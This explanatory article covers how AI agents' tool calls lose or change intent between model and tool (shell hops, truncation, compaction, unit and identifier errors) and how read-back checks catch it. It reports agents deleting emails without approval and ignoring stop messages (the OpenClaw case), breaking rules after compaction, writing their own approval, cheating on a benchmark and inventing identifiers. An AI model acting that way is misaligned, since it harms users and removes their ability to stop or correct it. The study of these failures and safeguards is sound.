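# How an AI model's intentions get lost on the way to a tool, and how read-back checks catch the loss

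## From a model's plan to a tool's action

A large language model produces text, so when it sends an email, changes a database record or refunds a customer, other software carries out the action. The model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives the values the tool should use. These named values, such as an amount or an order number, are called arguments. A program around the model, called the harness, picks up the call, executes it and returns the result. Several programs handle the instruction between the model and the tool, and the resulting action can differ from the one the model planned. Some of these differences produce an error message, but many do not. One way to find those is a read-back, in which the receiving side reports how it interpreted the call, or what it did, and a person or a program compares that report with what was meant.

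### The tool-call loop

For example, a shop's staff might use an AI assistant that has a tool named `refund_order`. One of them types "refund €40 on order 1182, but only after I say yes". The customer paid €120 for the order.

The harness sends the model the conversation together with a description of each available tool. Part of that description is a schema, a formal statement of which arguments the tool accepts and of what type: here, say, an order number as text and an amount as a whole number. The model asks for the go-ahead, the user says yes, and the model writes something like this:

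`{"name": "refund_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "1182", "amount": 40}}`

Nothing happens to the order until the harness parses the text, finds the code for `refund_order` and runs it. The harness then sends the model a new request with the earlier messages, the call and the result, which is also text. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that each call has an identifier, so that the harness can match results to calls when the model has written several at once. The model then answers the user or writes another call, in which case the cycle repeats. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps, from the request that lists the tools to the final response.

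Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and some code execution, on its own servers, and the loop runs there too. But according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, most tool traffic goes to tools that the application's developers wrote. The model receives the schema and description of such a tool before calling it and a text result afterwards, but never sees the code. If the description doesn't say that amounts are in cents, and the result is just "ok", a model that sends dollars has no other information from which to discover its mistake.

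The model's context window also limits the loop. This window is the number of tokens, or pieces of text about as long as a short word, that the model can take into account at once. The user's request, the tool descriptions, the calls and the results all share it. OpenAI counts tool definitions against the limit and bills for them as input, and it advises developers to offer fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. Every round adds a call and a result. When a long task fills the window, many harnesses replace older conversation with a summary, a step known as compaction. The model then has only the information about order 1182 that remains in the window.

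### The Model Context Protocol

A harness that talks to many services needs a common way to find out what each one offers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this, which PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) dates to 2024. A service puts its tools behind an MCP server, and the harness contains an MCP client. The client sends a `tools/list` request and gets back names, descriptions and schemas. To run a tool, it sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main developer kits. Downloads don't measure the number of users, but the standard is plainly in wide use.

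The July version of MCP removed sessions, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to link one call to the next. A server that has to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier, which the model copies into later calls as an ordinary argument. The protocol's developers prefer this because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools, but it also adds one more value that the model must copy correctly.

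*Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes two kinds of error in MCP. Protocol errors cover malformed requests and unknown tools. Tool execution errors cover well-formed calls that the tool cannot carry out, such as a booking for a date in the past, and their text is meant to help the model correct itself. Both kinds require something to be visibly wrong, so a mistaken request to refund 40 cents would trigger neither, because it is well formed and the tool can carry it out.

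### Five things that can differ

It helps to distinguish five things. The user's goal is what the person wants, which here is a €40 refund to the customer after approval. The model's plan is what the model intends to do to meet that goal. The emitted call is the tool call exactly as the model wrote it. The received call is the call as the tool parsed it. The effect is what changes in the world, here the balance on order 1182.

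Each of the five can differ from the one before it, and the plan is the hardest to observe. The log contains the emitted call, and an engineer can record the received call at the tool and look up the effect. The main evidence of the plan is the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI has developers pass a model's reasoning items back to it along with the tool results, so the reasoning is part of what the model works from in the next round. But it is only partial evidence of the plan, because it is also model output. Nothing in the loop forces the call to match it, and the harness executes the call whatever the reasoning contains. The reasoning can omit a consideration that shaped the call, or never state the value that ends up in an argument.

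*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines intent as the call the model emits, leaving aside both the model's goal and the user's. The paper aims to measure damage to the call on its way to the tool, and this definition separates that damage from mistakes the model made in writing the call. The drawback is that a foolish call counts as executed as intended if it reaches the tool unchanged.

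The refund can go wrong in three ways that show why the distinctions matter.

In one variant, the lost words are "only after I say yes". This condition governs when the model may write the call, but `refund_order` has no argument for it, so it exists only in the conversation. If the words drop out of the context window, the model will write an otherwise correct call too early.

In another case, the service counts in cents, as payment companies commonly do. Stripe takes refund amounts as a whole number in the currency's smallest unit. Square's *Working with Monetary Amounts* uses 400 for $4.00, but 2 for ¥2, because the Japanese yen has no smaller unit. To refund €40, a model must therefore write 4000. If it writes 40, it orders a refund of €0.40.

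In the last variant, the harness sends the call and the service refunds €40, but the call times out before the reply arrives. Either the harness resends the call or the model writes it again, and the customer receives €80. Stripe's rules would allow this, because they permit repeated partial refunds on one charge and reject a refund only if it exceeds the amount left. The second €40 refund would succeed on a €120 order but fail on a €60 order, where only €20 would be left.

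| | Condition lost | Cents for euros | Retry after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's goal | €40, after a yes | €40, after a yes | €40, after a yes |
| Model's plan | €40, now | €40, after a yes | €40, once |
| Emitted call | amount 40, too early | amount 40 | amount 40, once or twice |
| Received call | amount 40 | amount 40 | amount 40, twice |
| Effect | €40 without approval | €0.40 | €80 |

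The row for the received call shows the number 40 arriving intact in all three columns. Comparing the arguments sent with those received would find no fault in any of them, even though each column ends with the wrong action taken on the order.

### The hops between the model and the tool

Arguments also get damaged on the way to the tool. A hop is a step in which one program writes out the call and the next one parses it. Shell commands, lines of text that an operating system's command interpreter (the shell) executes, take the longest of the common paths. Yang and colleagues count five hops on it. Suppose the shop's refund tool is a command-line program and the model writes `refund --order 1182 --amount 40 --reason "late delivery"`.

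1. Tool serialization: the harness takes the command out of the model's structured text and writes it in the form in which it will pass it on.
2. Host wrapper: the harness surrounds the command with launch instructions of its own and hands the whole to a shell.
3. Shell parse: the shell splits the line into words, interprets special characters and works out which program to start.
4. Process interface: the operating system starts that program and gives it the list of words.
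5. Target parser: the program reads the list by its own rules, and takes the word after `--amount` to be a number.

A hop can change a call by removing its quotation marks. Some harnesses start PowerShell, a Windows shell, by appending the model's command to PowerShell's own command line. PowerShell parses that line once before it runs anything, which removes the quotation marks. The refund program then receives `late` as the reason and `delivery` as a stray extra word. If the program rejects the extra word, the model gets an error message about a command that was correct when it wrote it. If the program ignores the extra word, the received call differs from the emitted one, but there is no error message.

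Yang and colleagues call a path faithful when *r*ᵢ = *a* at every hop, where *a* is the action that the emitted call denotes and *r*ᵢ is the action that the receiver at hop *i* parses. The first divergence is the smallest *i* for which *r*ᵢ ≠ *a*. The definition compares actions because different texts can have the same meaning. For example, Bash, the usual shell on Linux, treats `1182` with and without quotation marks as the same word. Whether anything changed therefore has to be checked with the receiver's own parser. On Windows, Yang and colleagues found changes in 12.0% of the calls with code, escape sequences or long text that went through the Bash tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

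A structured web request goes through fewer steps than a shell command. The harness parses the model's text and writes the arguments into a request, and the service parses the request and assigns each value to a parameter of its own function. Because no shell reads the line, quotation marks and line breaks are less likely to cause errors. In the current MCP, the client also sends the tool's name twice, in a header that network equipment can read and in the body of the request. Servers reject the request if the two names differ, according to the release candidate that Model Context Protocol published in May 2026. But the same client writes both copies, and the check doesn't cover arguments such as the amount.

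The short path can also become the long one, because some MCP servers carry out requests by running shell commands of their own. As Yang and colleagues point out, a call to such a server depends on how the server launches the command, and the same hops occur on the server's side, where the harness can't observe them.

### Read-back before and after acting

A read-back has to come from the receiving side, as the cents variant shows. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that the client show the user a tool's inputs before it calls the server, but the protocol doesn't prescribe any particular form of interaction. Suppose the shop's harness follows both recommendations and displays "order 1182, amount 40", taken from the emitted call. The user assumes the amount is in euros and clicks yes, but the service reads it in cents. If the service had supplied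 the text, the prompt would have been "Refund €0.40 on order 1182?", and most people would not have approved it.

In read-back before acting, the receiver interprets the call, reports its interpretation and waits for a reply. The July version of MCP can support this. Instead of a result, a server may return a request for further input, and the client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. The example in the release candidate is the question "Delete 3 files?".

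Read-back after acting compares the state of the world with a postcondition, a statement that must be true if the action worked. For the refund, it could be "the refunds on order 1182 come to €40". The result of the tool call may be enough to check this if it includes the amount and not just a report of success. After a timeout there is no result, so the harness or the model has to look up the order. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, point out that retrying at that point risks repeating the action, while not retrying risks leaving it undone. Looking up the order settles whether to retry if the service's records are up to date. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests a wrapper that makes such a check before allowing any retry, and reports significantly fewer duplicate effects in every setting tested.

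A read-back before the action can prevent a mistake, but it shows only what the service expects to do. A read-back afterwards shows what the service did, but by then the shop has to accept any mistake or repair it. If the shop refunds €0.40 instead of €40, it can easily send the remaining €39.60. If it refunds €80, getting the extra €40 back from the customer is harder.

People who build and study these systems place the main safeguard at four different points. Some favour exact delivery, where the harness refuses to run any call it cannot pass to the tool with its meaning unchanged. Others favour read-back before acting, where the receiver repeats the call as it has interpreted it and nothing runs until someone or something confirms the match. Advocates of read-back after acting trust only the resulting state of the world, and want it checked before the model reports success or tries again.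 A fourth group expects some errors to get past every check, and wants people to be able to stop each action while it runs or undo it afterwards.

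## How token limits cut off instructions and calls

A model has an output limit as well as a context window. The output limit caps the length of a single response, so it can cut off a tool call before the model has finished writing it. The context window causes losses less directly, because harnesses shorten tool results and old conversation to stay within it. Models also make mistakes with long identifiers, which they have to reproduce one token at a time.

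### Calls that end in mid-argument

The developer sets the output limit for each request. A model's written reasoning usually counts towards it, so a model that reasons at length may have little room left for the tool call. Once the response reaches the limit, generation stops, even mid-word.

Suppose the shop's assistant has a tool for messages to the warehouse, and the model sets out to write "Send a replacement for order 1182 once the first parcel is back". If the limit falls after the order number, the harness receives this:

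`{"name": "message_warehouse", "arguments": {"order_id": "1182", "text": "Send a replacement for order 1182`

The response also includes a stop signal, a field that gives the reason generation ended. Anthropic's API returns `max_tokens` if the response hit the limit and `tool_use` if the model finished its call. In OpenAI's Chat Completions API, the corresponding values are `length` and `tool_calls`.

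A strict JSON parser rejects the text above, because one string and two brackets are still open. But some harnesses use a lenient parser, either because models occasionally forget a bracket or because the developers want to display a call while it is still arriving. A lenient parser adds the missing characters:

`{"name": "message_warehouse", "arguments": {"order_id": "1182", "text": "Send a replacement for order 1182"}}`

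This is valid JSON, and it satisfies the schema because both arguments are present and both are text. The warehouse sends the replacement at once, and no program along the way reports an error.

Numbers are even easier to damage, because they have no closing mark. If the limit cuts 4000 cents after the third digit, the repaired call refunds €4 instead of €40. Optional arguments after the cut disappear, and the tool uses its defaults. If the missing argument was `"dry_run": true`, a trial run could become a real one. A schema check catches the cut only when a required argument is missing or a value no longer fits its type.

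Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) may have run into this limit in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*. They had 11 open-weight models copy lists of 28-digit decimal numbers into Python code. The copy was complete in 41% of the 2,200 runs with 100 numbers, and in none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500. At 500, the two strongest models never got past 259 and 271 numbers, which the researchers took as a sign of either an output limit or a tendency to stop early. They couldn't tell which because they didn't have the output lengths, though they probably could have told from a saved stop signal. A program can still run with only half the list, so the loss might go unnoticed until someone checked the total.

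The obvious remedy is for the harness to refuse any call whose stop signal shows truncation, even if the text parses. It then has to raise the limit or have the model split the work, because the same request under the same limit is likely to fail again. The check works only if every library between the provider and the harness passes the signal on, and it covers only the output limit. The signal is still normal if the model stops halfway through a list on its own, or if a wrapper later cuts the command at a character limit. Yang and colleagues found that all ten harnesses they measured altered calls after the model had written them.

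### Results that reach the model in part

Tool results can be far too long for the context window. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studies agents that operate a water-chemistry simulator whose reports run to 846,800 characters. A harness can cut such a report to a fixed length and paste it into the conversation, or it can save the report to a file and give the model a pointer or a short preview, so the model can search the file or read chosen lines.

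When the harness cuts a tool's result short, the model can make a well-formed call that takes the wrong action. Say the shop's order tool returns the history of order 1182, oldest entry first, and the harness keeps only the beginning. If a colleague refunded the customer this morning, that entry is at the end, so the model doesn't see it and orders a second refund. Keeping the end instead would save this entry but might lose an early note that the customer had disputed the charge. An unmarked partial history looks like a complete one, so it helps if the harness marks the cut and shows how much it left out. The model can then request the rest.

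Saving the result to a file preserves everything, but the model has to find and read the right part. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* cites earlier work in which a table of contents lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Harnesses also remove results that the model has already read. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that keeps roughly the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces older output with a placeholder, leaving the tool's name and arguments in place. This made little difference to the models' scores at replicating research papers. Anthropic has reported a 29% improvement on an internal search test from clearing old results. Clearing is often harmless or even useful, but if a value appeared only in a cleared result, the model has to fetch it again or guess.

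### Conditions lost in compaction

Most coding harnesses compact the conversation into a summary when it fills 90–95% of the context window. The model usually writes this summary. For the refund, it might read: "User wants €40 refunded on order 1182. Next step: issue the refund." Both sentences are accurate, but they omit the condition "only after I say yes."

Salle and colleagues measured this loss on a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. The task prompt contains three rules: no copying of the original program, no internet access, and no implementation that derives from or wraps the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The loss grows because each summary builds on the previous one, and a missing rule is never restored. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex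 dropped 2.73, although the summarisation prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. In these runs the cheating started before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain when it began.

The same researchers extracted 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary omitted 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second AI judge. Summaries left out only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the user's prohibitions. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue, and that it needs working instructions and prohibitions only to continue correctly. A model can also recover a half-built feature by rereading its files, but a prohibition typically exists only in the conversation.

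A missing rule changes what models do. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on email to addresses outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model complied while the rule was in view. After one compaction, the models complied in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. To rule out conversation length as the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a long uncompacted conversation and saw no violations. A summary without the rule produced violations 60% of the time, and putting the rule back into that summary reduced them to zero.

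Chen's summaries were deliberately short. Lengthening them from 15 words to 300 raised the rule's survival rate from 23% to 88%. The harm fell mainly on arbitrary company rules, for which violations rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for norms that models tend to follow unprompted, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that only 17% of instructions survived on average, a much lower rate than Salle and colleagues reported. Their test was harsher because they planted each instruction only once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, and most of their summarisers were small open-weight models whose summaries were under 900 tokens. With 10,000 tokens of tool-use conversation, about 90% of instructions survived. No single rate of loss applies across these studies,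 but even the mildest found that real users lose about a third of their prohibitions in one compaction.

### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known case involves Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to sort her email. She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), this had gone well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Then she connected her real inbox, which was much larger.

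The agent began deleting emails through terminal commands. One command included a comment describing a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue, who was following along on her phone, asked at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, with a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old. A stop message is just another message in the conversation unless the harness treats it as a command, so Yue had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. There she killed all the processes, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports. By then the agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

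Yue says that the larger inbox triggered compaction, which made the agent lose her instruction. Windows Central presents this as fact, whereas Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, attributes it to her as a belief. There seems to be no independent confirmation. The screenshots fit her account, but they would look the same if the instruction had still been in the context window and the model had failed to follow it. The summary that the agent was working from would show whether the instruction had survived. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports that the agent later acknowledged the violation and apologised, but a model can write such an apology in response to a complaint regardless of what was in its context when it deleted the emails.

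Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could have this effect. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, an inbox of 460 emails and an instruction much like Yue's, and compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any session. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary kept the approval condition in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in only 2 of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. These rates are rough because the 100 sessions came from 20 separate summaries, each continued five times. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it can't show what happened on her computer.

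### Keeping a condition in force

Asking for better summaries helps only a little. When Wang and colleagues used a prompt that targeted such instructions, their survival rate in long chats stayed below 40%. Repeating the condition after compaction works better, but 13 sessions in the inbox experiment still had unapproved deletions. In one of them the agent wrote its own approval, and in another it asked for confirmation while it was already deleting.

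A stronger remedy is to keep conditions out of the text being summarised. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instruction to a separate list, and append this list to every summary. Between 90% and 95% of instructions survived, and accuracy on two-option test questions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Chen's version reinserts the rule after every compaction. It added about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in the main test, although he also reports cases where it fails. Rules in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, stayed intact in his tests because the harness didn't compact that message.

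All of this depends on someone or something recognising the condition. The small model is prompted to skip instructions that concern only the current task and to discard uncertain cases, so it might well leave out "Refund €40 on order 1182, but only after I say yes". Even if a condition is on the list, the model may fail to follow it.

Enforcing confirmation in code avoids this last problem. In the inbox experiment, the delete tool ran whenever the model called it. A harness could instead refuse to run the tool until the user pressed a button, and store that approval outside the conversation. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a rule of this type, in which each tool declares its effects and a destructive call is safe only if it follows a proposal that the user has confirmed. The paper's verifier checks this by replaying the record of calls, but a harness could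 apply the same rule before running each call.

The weak point is declaring what to lock and under what conditions. Yue's agent deleted emails with terminal commands, so a lock on a tool named `delete_email` would not have stopped it. A lock on the terminal would have to recognise a deletion inside any command the model might write, or ask for approval so often that the user stopped reading the requests. Some conditions, such as "refund only if the complaint seems genuine", can't be stated exactly enough for a program to check.

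### Identifiers copied token by token

Many services identify records by a UUID, a string of 32 hexadecimal digits with hyphens. To use one in a call, the model has to write it out again token by token, and any token can be wrong. In ordinary prose, the surrounding words make many errors unlikely. Haque and colleagues point out that when the digits are random, the neighbouring digits don't help the model recover from a mistake.

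A developer posted an example in the OpenAI forum thread *Gpt-4.1-mini breaks the GUUIDs* in which GPT-4.1-mini changed the last group of the identifier `8dbe6430-8164-473a-abf5-333181908ab1` to `333181908abf5`, which is one character too long. The wrong ending, `abf5`, matches the group before it.

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits this slip. A model could copy by position, taking the twentieth character of the source when it writes the twentieth character of the copy. Or it could copy by context, finding where the last few characters occurred in the source and writing what came next. The paper's experiments suggest that models mix the two methods. Copying by context goes wrong when the same characters occur twice, as `ab` does in the forum example. On strings built to contain many repeats, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro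 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all made errors, and for longer strings the share of perfect copies often fell well below half.

Guo, Yang and colleagues found in *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) that frontier models copy random text almost flawlessly and fail mainly on long runs of the same character. A random UUID is short and has few repeats, so a current frontier model should rarely miscopy one. The exact rate is unclear because nobody seems to have published one for identifiers miscopied into tool calls.

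Invented identifiers may be the bigger problem. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory assistant based on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. When someone asked about faults at the bonding station, the model searched for "BOND-1" instead of the station's real identifier, S4. The search found no records, and the model reported that the station had no quality problems. Across 72 tool calls, it made up 43% of the identifiers. Compaction and clipping create the conditions for a model to invent identifiers, rather than miscopy them, by removing the real ones from the context window.

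The form of an identifier affects whether anyone notices a mistake in copying it. A miscopied UUID almost certainly matches no record, so a refund that uses it would fail with an error, although a search might return no results instead of an error. A short order number is easier to copy, but if the model writes 1128 instead of 1182, it probably refunds another customer.

One remedy is to let the model refer to a value instead of copying it. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, the model can write a reference such as `$1.order_id`, and the program that executes the calls fills in the value from the result of call 1. This works only for results of earlier calls in the same turn, so the model must still copy an identifier from last week's conversation. The software company BoundaryML describes another approach, which replaces each UUID with a small integer before it reaches the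 model and restores the UUID afterwards. The harness must keep the table of replacements for as long as the model might use them. The swap also loses the protection of UUIDs, because a wrong integer is likely to point to another real record.

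## How arguments depart from the plan or change meaning at the tool

A tool call can be complete, reach the tool unchanged and still contain a wrong value. Sometimes the model writes an argument that doesn't match the user's request or the model's own plan. In other cases the argument matches the plan, but the tool interprets it differently from what the model intended.

### Errors in filling in arguments

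*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts argument errors into five categories. Three annotators studied the calls of ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools, and revised the categories until they agreed almost perfectly.

- Missing information: the model omits an argument that the task needs.
- Redundant information: the model adds an argument that the user never mentioned, such as a limit on the number of results.
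- Hallucinated name: the model uses an argument name that the tool doesn't have.
- Task deviation: the value doesn't fit the request, such as the region "US" for a question about Australia.
- Specification mismatch: the value breaks the tool's documented rules, such as "Australia" where the tool wants an abbreviation.

A tool may well reject "Australia" in that last example. But "US" is a valid region, so the tool returns a normal-looking result for the wrong country.

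To find out what causes these errors, Xiong and colleagues collected 600 reference runs for each of four models. They then altered the tool descriptions, the user's request or the results of earlier calls in 15 ways and checked whether the model still wrote the same arguments.

The models deviated from the task most often when one value was removed from the user's request, in 42% to 59% of runs. The tests were single-turn, so the models could not ask the user for the missing value, and the figure mainly shows how readily they invent one. In some runs, the model could still recover the value, either by working it out from the rest of the request, as when the code "ja" was removed from "Japanese language (ja)", or by finding another tool that could supply it.

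A wrong data type in the tool description led to specification mismatches in 20.5% to 24% of runs, while no other alteration raised the rate above 8%. Hallucinated names, which the researchers attribute to the models themselves, stayed below 4% under every alteration.

Some of the other rates are hard to interpret. When only the naming style of the keys in a tool's result changed, GPT-3.5-Turbo still deviated from the task in 19% of runs, compared with under 1% for ToolLLaMA. Much of GPT-3.5-Turbo's figure may be ordinary variation between runs. All four models also date from 2024 or earlier.

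*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. In one of them, a 2024 study, models tended to make up plausible values for missing arguments when they could have asked a question.

Newer models still struggle with unclear requests. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with simulated users who left things out, changed their minds or contradicted themselves. No model completed more than 40% of the tasks overall, and nearly all did worse with these users than with cooperative ones. The score covers more than arguments, because a run succeeds only if the model also makes every necessary call in a permitted order. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 real conversations, and it found such user behaviour in 22.6% of them, most often a request with too little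 detail.

### Whether the call matches the reasoning

A model could also reason its way to the right action and then write a call for a different one. Such outright contradictions seem to be rare.

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker. Some players wrote their reasoning, then a line with their decision, then the action in JSON. The action contradicted the decision line in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, though only 62% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's responses included a decision line that could be compared.

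Wang measured much higher rates of contradiction, 26% of cases for Haiku and 22% for Flash-Lite, when a program inferred the decision from phrases in the reasoning, such as "should raise". Nearly all were false alarms, because the reasoning mentions several options in passing and the program often picked the wrong one. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, similarly reports that three rules for extracting the final answer gave the same set of maths solutions scores between 54.59% and 90.37%. Anyone comparing a model's intention with its call should therefore have the model state the intention in a fixed format.

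A model's decision and its tool call can match and both be wrong. In one poker hand, Haiku estimated its share of the pot at 42% and wrote down a rule to raise with anything above about 22%. It then decided only to match the bet, and did so. In about a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, the decision contradicted a rule the model had just stated. A check that compared the decision with the call would have missed all of these errors. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% to 6.8% of all decisions.

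Poker also makes the last step easy because there are only a few actions to choose from. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied coding agents, whose calls contain searches, file edits and test commands. They labelled 120 runs by hand and found that the action didn't match the preceding thought in 1.4% to 3.7% of rounds, depending on the agent. In one run, an agent had a plausible fix for a bug and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix. The confusion prolonged the run from round 6 to round 38.

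The mismatches were more frequent in failed runs. For the agent OpenHands, they made up 3.5% of rounds in failed runs and 1.0% in successful ones. This doesn't prove that mismatches cause failure, because a hard task could produce both. The labels recorded only whether the action followed logically from the thought, so a wrong number in a sensible command could have gone unnoticed.

Larger gaps appear when researchers test separately whether a model can tell that it needs a tool. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares these judgements with what models do in tasks that always require a tool. A version of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than the reverse, by 42.6 percentage points. With extended reasoning, the difference was 2.0 points. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reads the judgement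 from a model's internal activity and also finds that the main problem lies between the judgement and the call. Both papers study whether the model calls a tool at all, and the rates for wrong arguments could be quite different.

### What constrained decoding guarantees

Many providers can force a model's output to fit a tool's schema, using a method called constrained decoding. For each token it writes, a model scores every token in its vocabulary. The decoder tracks where the output stands in the schema and rules out every token that would make a valid call impossible, so the next token comes from those that remain. In the refund call, once the model has written `"amount": `, the decoder permits digits and perhaps a minus sign, but no letters or quotation marks. If the schema lists the permitted argument names and excludes all others, the model can't output an invented one.

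Constrained decoding works well for errors of form. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) describes a model that wrote `PerPage` for an argument named `perPage`, which the constraint corrected. Every constrained call in that test satisfied its schema, but some still failed because they contained a wrong value that the schema could not exclude. In the refund example, 40 and 4000 are both whole numbers, so the decoder permits either.

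A stricter schema would catch more errors. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) gives the example of Google Calendar, where the description of `maxResults` sets a limit of 250 entries that the schema omits. The schema language can express this limit, so a decoder could have enforced it. A schema could also restrict a currency to a list of permitted codes, but no fixed schema can contain the correct refund amount for this customer.

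Constrained decoding can also hide a problem. Suppose the user says "refund Alex's order" and Alex has two. Without constraints, the model might ask which one to refund. If the decoder forces a tool call, the model has to write some order number, and the harness runs the call. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, describes this risk as turning visible format failures into valid wrong decisions. One model in the study improved under constraints, because its unconstrained JSON had been poor.

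*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found that restricting Qwen2.5-7B to a list of valid tool names raised its rate of correct tool selection on one benchmark from 49.5% to 78.1%. On a different test, which includes requests that no tool fits, the same restriction lowered the score of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B from 83.6% to 60.9%. The paper suggests that the list pushed the model towards naming a tool even when none was appropriate.

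Benchmarks can miss wrong values too. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores validity and correctness separately, which is better than only counting valid outputs. But half of its correctness score for tool calls is for choosing the right function and half is for including the required arguments, so a refund call with the wrong amount, such as 40 cents, would still get full marks.

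### Calls that the tool reads differently

Even if the model writes exactly what it planned, the tool may interpret the call differently. The shop from the earlier examples illustrates six ways this can happen.

Unit mistakes also happen with quantities other than money. Say a tool for shipping labels has an argument named `weight`. The model writes 2 for a parcel of two kilograms, the carrier's service takes it as two grams, and the label has too little postage. If the argument were named `weight_grams`, the model would probably write 2000.

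Times can also be misread. Suppose the model books a courier to collect a parcel from a customer in Paris at `2026-10-12T09:00`. The timestamp has no time zone, so the courier company's server treats it as UTC, the international reference time. Paris is two hours ahead of UTC on that date, so the courier arrives at 11:00 local time. Writing `2026-10-12T09:00+02:00` would have removed the ambiguity. In the parcel, courier and cents examples, the tool receives exactly the call the model emitted.

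Large whole numbers can change during parsing. JSON doesn't limit their size, but JavaScript's usual number format can represent every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³ (9,007,199,254,740,992). If the model tries to cancel order 9007199254740993, a JavaScript program rounds the number to 9007199254740992, and the shop cancels that order instead, if it exists. Comparing the received call with the emitted one would reveal the change. Services can avoid the problem by treating identifiers as text.

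An argument that the model omits can matter as much as one it fills in. Suppose a customer accepts a €40 refund for a scratched lamp and keeps the lamp. The refund tool has an optional argument, `restock`, which defaults to true. Nobody mentioned stock, so the model omits the argument, and the tool adds the lamp to the shop's inventory even though the customer still has it. The refund is correct, so a check of the amount would miss the error.

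The opposite problem arises when the model includes a field that the tool doesn't define. Suppose the shop needs to send a recall notice to everyone who bought a particular lamp. The model calls `send_notice` with `"product": "lamp-7"`, but the tool's filter is named `sku`. The service ignores the unknown field, applies no filter and sends the notice to every customer. Rejecting unknown fields would prevent this, but JSON Schema, the usual language for tool schemas, permits extra fields unless the developer forbids them.

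Field names can also differ between models. Red Hat, a software company, explains that some models put a call's values under "arguments" and others under "parameters". A parser written for the first label may find nothing under it and pass on an empty set of values without an error. If the shop switched to a cheaper model that used the other label, a request for Alex Chen's orders could run with no customer name and return every customer's orders. Red Hat also warns of parsers that treat part of the model's reasoning as the call and extract arguments from it. An agent can therefore start making wrong calls after a model update, even though nobody has changed the tools.

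### The right tool and the wrong record

A valid identifier can point to the wrong person or thing. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) give the example of an agent that is asked to "email Alex about the launch" and emails the wrong Alex. They call this an entity binding failure, meaning that the agent chose the right tool but matched the user's words to the wrong record.

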